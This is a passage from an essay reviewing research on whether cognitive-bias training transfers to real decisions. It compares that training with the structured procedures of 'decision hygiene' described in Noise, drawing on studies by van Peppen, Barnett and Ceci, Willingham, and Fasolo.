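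The trauma game, the police course and Becoming a Man changed what people did in real life, and each had people practise something close to the behaviour researchers later measured. In the trauma game, for instance, doctors practised choosing which patients to transfer. General lessons have a weaker record outside tests. The statistics course changed how students explained sporting results, and the detective game seems to have changed only a minority of decisions in the racing case.

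Most of the successful lessons also let people practise and gave them feedback. But lessons with more practice were often longer, and their tests tended to resemble the practice. The police course and Becoming a Man also taught people to calm down. The trauma game's effect over a year doesn't show that the effect of one lesson lasts a year, because doctors played again every quarter. The McMaster students practised on cases without any clear benefit. With eleven results and seven columns of differences, nobody can tell from the table which condition mattered.

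Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. For example, the experiment on the law of large numbers randomly assigned participants to different lessons, and teaching the rule and examples together worked better than teaching either alone.

### Noticing, remembering and applying

The psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), divide transfer into steps. A person has to recognise that something they learned is relevant, recall it, and apply it to the new problem. If each chance below assumes that the person has managed the steps before it, then:

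chance of using a rule well = chance of noticing × chance of remembering × chance of applying

Suppose a trained manager notices 30% of the occasions when a rule would help, remembers the rule on 80% of those, and then applies it correctly 70% of the time. The manager will use the rule correctly on 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 17% of occasions. On a test that makes the rule's relevance obvious, the manager will notice every occasion and use the rule correctly on 56% of them. If a better lesson raised correct application from 70% to 90%, correct use would rise by 16 percentage points on the test but by only 5 in ordinary life.

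Unprompted decisions are therefore the hard test of training, as Kahneman argued when he doubted that training would work. A classic experiment shows how much it can matter whether people notice that something they know is relevant. People had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that also damage healthy tissue, which can be done by aiming several weak rays at it from different directions. Some had just read a story about rebels attacking a fortress that offered a perfect analogy, but they couldn't solve the problem. Willingham reports in American Educator's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020) that just mentioning that the story might help raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

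Applying a rule can also be hard because people often already have an answer they like. One test question used by the Dutch psychologist Lara van Peppen and her colleagues describes a new HIV vaccine developed in the Netherlands. It states that if a country develops a vaccine against a virus, the risk of that virus is higher there than elsewhere. Students are asked whether it follows that the risk of HIV is higher in the Netherlands. It does, but the conclusion sounds absurd, and students have to set that reaction aside to answer correctly.

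*Adieu Bias*, a training study with French speakers, cites evidence that people who give biased answers to reasoning puzzles often sense that something is wrong but don't know how to reach the right answer. This is a reason to teach them how to solve such problems as well as warn them about the mistake. But puzzles prompt people to look for a catch, so the same people might not sense a mistake in an ordinary meeting.

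### Which step stops people?

In *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021), Van Peppen and colleagues tested the three steps. They used a 15-minute video and four practice problems with feedback to teach Dutch students to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The students then answered questions of the type they had practised, questions that put the same logic into a short news article, and card puzzles like those in the detective game. The table shows the share of available points they earned.

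| Type of question | 188 psychology students, before | After | 97 laboratory science and chemistry students, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised type | 42% | 65% | 38% | 65% |
| Same logic in a news article | 25% | 61% | 22% | 52% |
| Card puzzles | 17% | 35% | 17% | 36% |

For the articles and card puzzles, the researchers randomly assigned students to four groups. One group got no help, one got a hint that the rules from the lesson applied, one got the hint and was told to write down the rules from memory, and one got the hint and a printed copy of the rules. No group did clearly better than another. Since even a copy of the rules didn't clearly help, the main difficulty was probably applying them.

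This is reasonable evidence about what happens minutes after a lesson, when students hardly need a hint that it is relevant, but it doesn't show whether they would think of the rules a month later. The experiments were also too small to detect a modest benefit reliably, and the psychology students who wrote down more of the rules did better on the articles (a correlation of 0.41), so forgetting may have played some part. There was no untrained group, so some of the gain could have come from taking the test twice.

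This result fits the tumour experiment, because splitting a ray is easy once someone thinks of it, whereas the logic of a card puzzle is hard even with instructions. People may need only a reminder at the right moment to apply a simple rule, but they need more practice to apply a difficult one.

### What kind of practice helps

In further experiments, van Peppen's group tried teaching methods that had worked in other subjects. In *Effects of Self-explaining on Learning and Transfer of Critical Thinking Skills* (van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2018), students who had to explain their answers to themselves did no better on new tasks and did worse on some tasks they had practised.

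The researchers next tried mixing different types of problem. Mixed practice helps in mathematics, perhaps because students have to work out which method each problem needs. Transfer requires a similar skill, recognising when a method applies. But van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to avoid biased reasoning*, found no sign that mixed practice improved learning or transfer in a laboratory experiment with 85 students or a classroom experiment with 117.

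Worked examples, which show the solution step by step, helped with the types of problem students had practised. In the laboratory, students who studied examples improved from 24% to 69%, while those who solved problems themselves improved from 25% to 53%. In the classroom, students who studied examples improved from 39% to 72%, and those who solved problems improved from 42% to 58%. But the classroom students averaged only 32% on types of task they had not practised, and the questions testing these were too unreliable for the researchers to compare the groups.

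In *Enhancing students’ critical thinking skills*, 170 students either solved problems or studied correct solutions, wrong solutions, or both side by side. They were still better at the reasoning tasks nine months later, but none of the four methods produced more transfer to other tasks than the rest.

Comparing problems that look different but share a structure is a more promising method. Willingham describes an experiment in which business students read two stories, one about companies with a shipping problem and one about friends planning a holiday, that were both resolved by the same type of contract. Two weeks later, students who had compared the stories were more likely to use that solution on a new problem than students who had only read them.

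Aczel and colleagues applied this idea to bias in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, noting that people must recognise when to use what they have learned. Four weeks after practising such comparisons, participants did better on a combined score for four statistical biases, though not clearly on any one of them. Of those participants, 58% said they remembered deciding something differently because of the training, compared with 32% of people who had learned about the same biases through definitions and strategies. Whether training changed people's decisions is the right question to ask, but people who enjoyed a course may remember using it more often than they did.

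### Far in what way?

Van Peppen and colleagues call the card puzzles "far transfer", although students solved them on the same computer within minutes of the lesson. Barnett and Ceci argue that such vagueness about what counts as "far" has kept the dispute over transfer going for a century. They propose describing transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what people carry over: how specific the skill is, whether researchers measure speed, accuracy or approach, and whether people must think of using the skill themselves. The other six concern how far the new setting differs from the old in subject, place, time, purpose, social situation and form, such as written or spoken.

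A lesson can travel far in one dimension and hardly at all in another.

| Test | Subject | Place | Purpose | Time since training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch card puzzles | Related logic | Same room | A test | Minutes |
| Racing case | Unfamiliar | Same school | Coursework | Up to 7 weeks |
| Trauma transfers | Same as the lesson | Hospital | Treating patients | Usually under 3 months, with refreshers |

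The trauma result shows that doctors can take a skill from a screen to the emergency room, but not that they would use it on a different kind of decision. The racing case gives some evidence that people can apply a skill to a different kind of decision, but little that they can carry it into a new setting. Differences like these are why Barnett and Ceci reject a single effect size for far transfer. A hospital or school could not use an average of these results to predict what training would achieve, because the average would depend on how much the researchers' tests happened to differ from the training.

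### Does good thinking depend on knowing the subject?

Willingham argues against general thinking lessons, starting from these failures of transfer. He accepts that some principles hold in every subject, but says people often need subject knowledge to use them. For example, an experimenter may know that two groups should be alike in every relevant way except the treatment, but in a study of learning, they must know the research on learning to tell which differences are relevant. He also cites evidence that neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly. He recommends that schools decide what good thinking requires in each subject, teach it along with the necessary facts, and return to the most important skills over three to five years.

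The best evidence that training can carry over comes from experiments in which people applied a rule they had learned in one subject to another. People who learned the law of large numbers through sport could use it on problems about ability tests, although less well after two weeks. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, report that training people to ignore sunk costs in financial decisions made them better at ignoring time they had already spent, and that training on time also helped with money. Social science students' gains in statistical reasoning, which *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* cites in support of training, also suggest that training can carry over.

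These results are hard to reconcile with the view that every thinking skill is specific to one subject. But they concern rules that people can state in a sentence and apply to facts they already have. The students in the racing case had all the figures they needed, whereas the Brazilian residents had to supply medical knowledge themselves and did better on the diseases they had practised. A school could reasonably teach a few statistical rules across subjects and still follow Willingham's advice for most other things.

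### One study of transfer

In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet looked for studies that had tested people at least two weeks after training or had secretly measured their behaviour in a realistic setting. Only 12 of the 52 articles they screened were adequate, and just one of those, the study of the racing case, tested both retention and transfer.

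Eleven of the 12 studies used games or videos, and most covered the same few biases, which matter to intelligence analysts. Effects lasted up to 12 weeks. Games usually did better than videos, but in one experiment none of the three games still outperformed the video after 12 weeks. People who watched a video unrelated to bias also became less biased over eight weeks, presumably because they had taken the test before, but they improved less than people who played the games.

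Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that training substantially improves real decisions. That was a fair summary in 2021, but part of their argument rests on a misreading. The 19% reported for the racing case is the relative fall in wrong choices, which they treat as the share of students who showed transfer and call too low to be substantial. More than a quarter of students chose correctly even without training, so they had no wrong choice to correct.

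They also suspect that the game taught a "trick" for testing hypotheses without reducing the underlying bias. They may be right, but a trick that people use without a reminder is worth teaching. The problem comes only if a trainer promises more, for example that students will also stop selectively remembering the evidence that suits them.

The trauma and police trials have since added randomised evidence from real work, though both programmes taught much more than how to avoid a list of biases. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, a 2025 paper on logic training, still describes the evidence on whether training reduces bias as contradictory.

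### Why *Noise* prefers procedure

Decision hygiene mostly avoids the problem of noticing, because people only have to follow a procedure. Sibony gives another reason for it in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. A company whose projects always finish late knows which way its estimates are wrong and can correct them. He says most decisions probably have no such obvious bias, and different errors push them in different directions. Training against the wrong bias can do harm. For example, training against overconfidence might worsen the forecasts of the Canadian intelligence analysts, which were already underconfident.

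Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, compare decision hygiene to handwashing, which protects people from germs they can't identify. Decision hygiene also suits people who can't see their own biases. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Noise*, the book recommends appointing a "decision observer" to watch for signs of bias in a group, since people spot bias more easily in others than in themselves.

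The clearest case for procedure is the arithmetic of averaging. If *n* people judge independently, then:

mean squared error of their average = bias² + noise² / *n*

The underwriters in the earlier example had a bias of 3 and noise of 4, so a single quote had a mean squared error of 25. Averaging four independent quotes reduces the error to 9 + 16/4 = 13, although none of the underwriters has become a better judge. Training that removed all the bias from a single quote would reduce the error only to 16. However, averaging more quotes can't reduce the error below 9, because it doesn't remove the bias they share. Combining that training with averaging four quotes would reduce the error to 4.

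The quotes have to be independent. If the underwriters' deviations from the typical quote have a correlation of *r*, the noise term becomes:

noise² × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*)

With four quotes and a correlation of 0.5, this is 16 × 0.625 = 10, and the total error is 19 instead of 13. Sibony's example is a meeting where the boss gives an inflation forecast first and everyone else adjusts their own forecast towards it. Asking people to write down their estimates before the discussion prevents this and takes almost no effort.

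In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman Noise and Decision Making* (2022), Kahneman puts even more weight on structure, calling it the most important recommendation of decision hygiene. His model is the structured job interview, in which the interviewer rates qualities such as diligence and relevant experience separately before deciding whether to hire someone. He says no interview predicts success at work very well, but structured interviews are clearly better than unstructured ones. He expects structure to improve other decisions in the same way, and thinks considering each part separately will also reduce bias by stopping people from jumping to a conclusion.

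Structure does not always help, though the expectation that it will is plausible. In one online experiment, 300 people read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted how likely they were to reoffend. Before each prediction, one group answered reflective questions meant to structure the decision. Another group learned how noisy earlier participants' predictions had been, a third learned halfway through how noisy their own predictions were, and a fourth got no help. None of the methods reduced noise. This is stronger evidence against mild prompts than against full decision hygiene, because nobody averaged independent judgements or had to rate each part of a case separately. The checklist tool for doctors also had no measurable effect.

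Procedures have one practical advantage over training. An insurer that doesn't know the right premium can still check whether a procedure has reduced noise, but it can't check whether a course has reduced bias.

### What procedures still need from people

A police officer facing a man who has just run from a car can't collect four independent opinions. Many other decisions are too quick, too rare or too minor for a formal process, and Sibony accepts that reducing noise is not always worthwhile. People can at least use their training in these situations, though they often fail to.

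A procedure also depends on people being willing to adopt it and follow it properly. Kahneman says many organisations have information showing they have a noise problem but don't want to look at it, because it makes people look bad and they don't know what to do. A manager who doubts that independent ratings are useful may announce a preference before asking for them. An interviewer who has already chosen a candidate can give that person high marks for every quality, and the form will still look structured. Teaching people why the rules exist could prevent some of this, though it might not stop someone who wants to get their own way.

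Decision observers need training too, since they have to recognise signs of bias during a meeting. Such training may be easier to apply to observing others than to correcting oneself, because the observer's whole job is to notice bias. The detective game and its rival film made people better at naming biases, which would be directly useful to observers, but this improvement had faded considerably after eight weeks.

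### No direct comparison

Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias, published between 1986 and 2022. Of these, 32 tested what they call debiasing, which includes training, warnings and feedback. Another 62 tested choice architecture, meaning changes to the options or how they are presented, such as making the best option the default. Six combined the two approaches, but none of the 100 compared them directly.

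Comparing results across the studies would not show whether debiasing or choice architecture works better, because a larger effect for either could come from the setting or the type of decision. More than a third of the choice architecture studies took place in the field, compared with five of the 32 debiasing studies. The choice architecture studies were also larger, averaging about 2,250 participants compared with about 230.

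Choice architecture also differs from decision hygiene. An employer has to decide which pension plan is best before making it the default, whereas independent estimates are useful when nobody knows the answer. Fasolo and colleagues even count averaging one's own estimates as debiasing. Only two of the 100 experiments studied group decisions, where much of decision hygiene applies.

Fasolo and colleagues suggest that training suits complex or unfamiliar decisions, and that choice architecture suits stable ones where someone has already identified the best option. The advice is sensible, but they based it largely on the kinds of decision that researchers had chosen to study, and they present it as something to test. One of those colleagues, Scopelliti, also helped run the racing case experiment, so she is not a neutral judge of training. Combining the two approaches has had mixed results. Training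 helped with a transport decision when researchers also displayed the information differently, but it did not have the desired effect in another study that changed the structure of the decision.

An insurer could run the missing comparison by randomly assigning underwriters to a course, to a procedure with separate ratings and independent quotes, to both, or to neither. To measure bias as well as noise, it would need past cases with known claims costs. After a few months, it could withdraw the procedure and add unmarked test cases to the underwriters' ordinary work. If those who had used the procedure immediately went back to quoting as they had before, they had been following it without learning from it.
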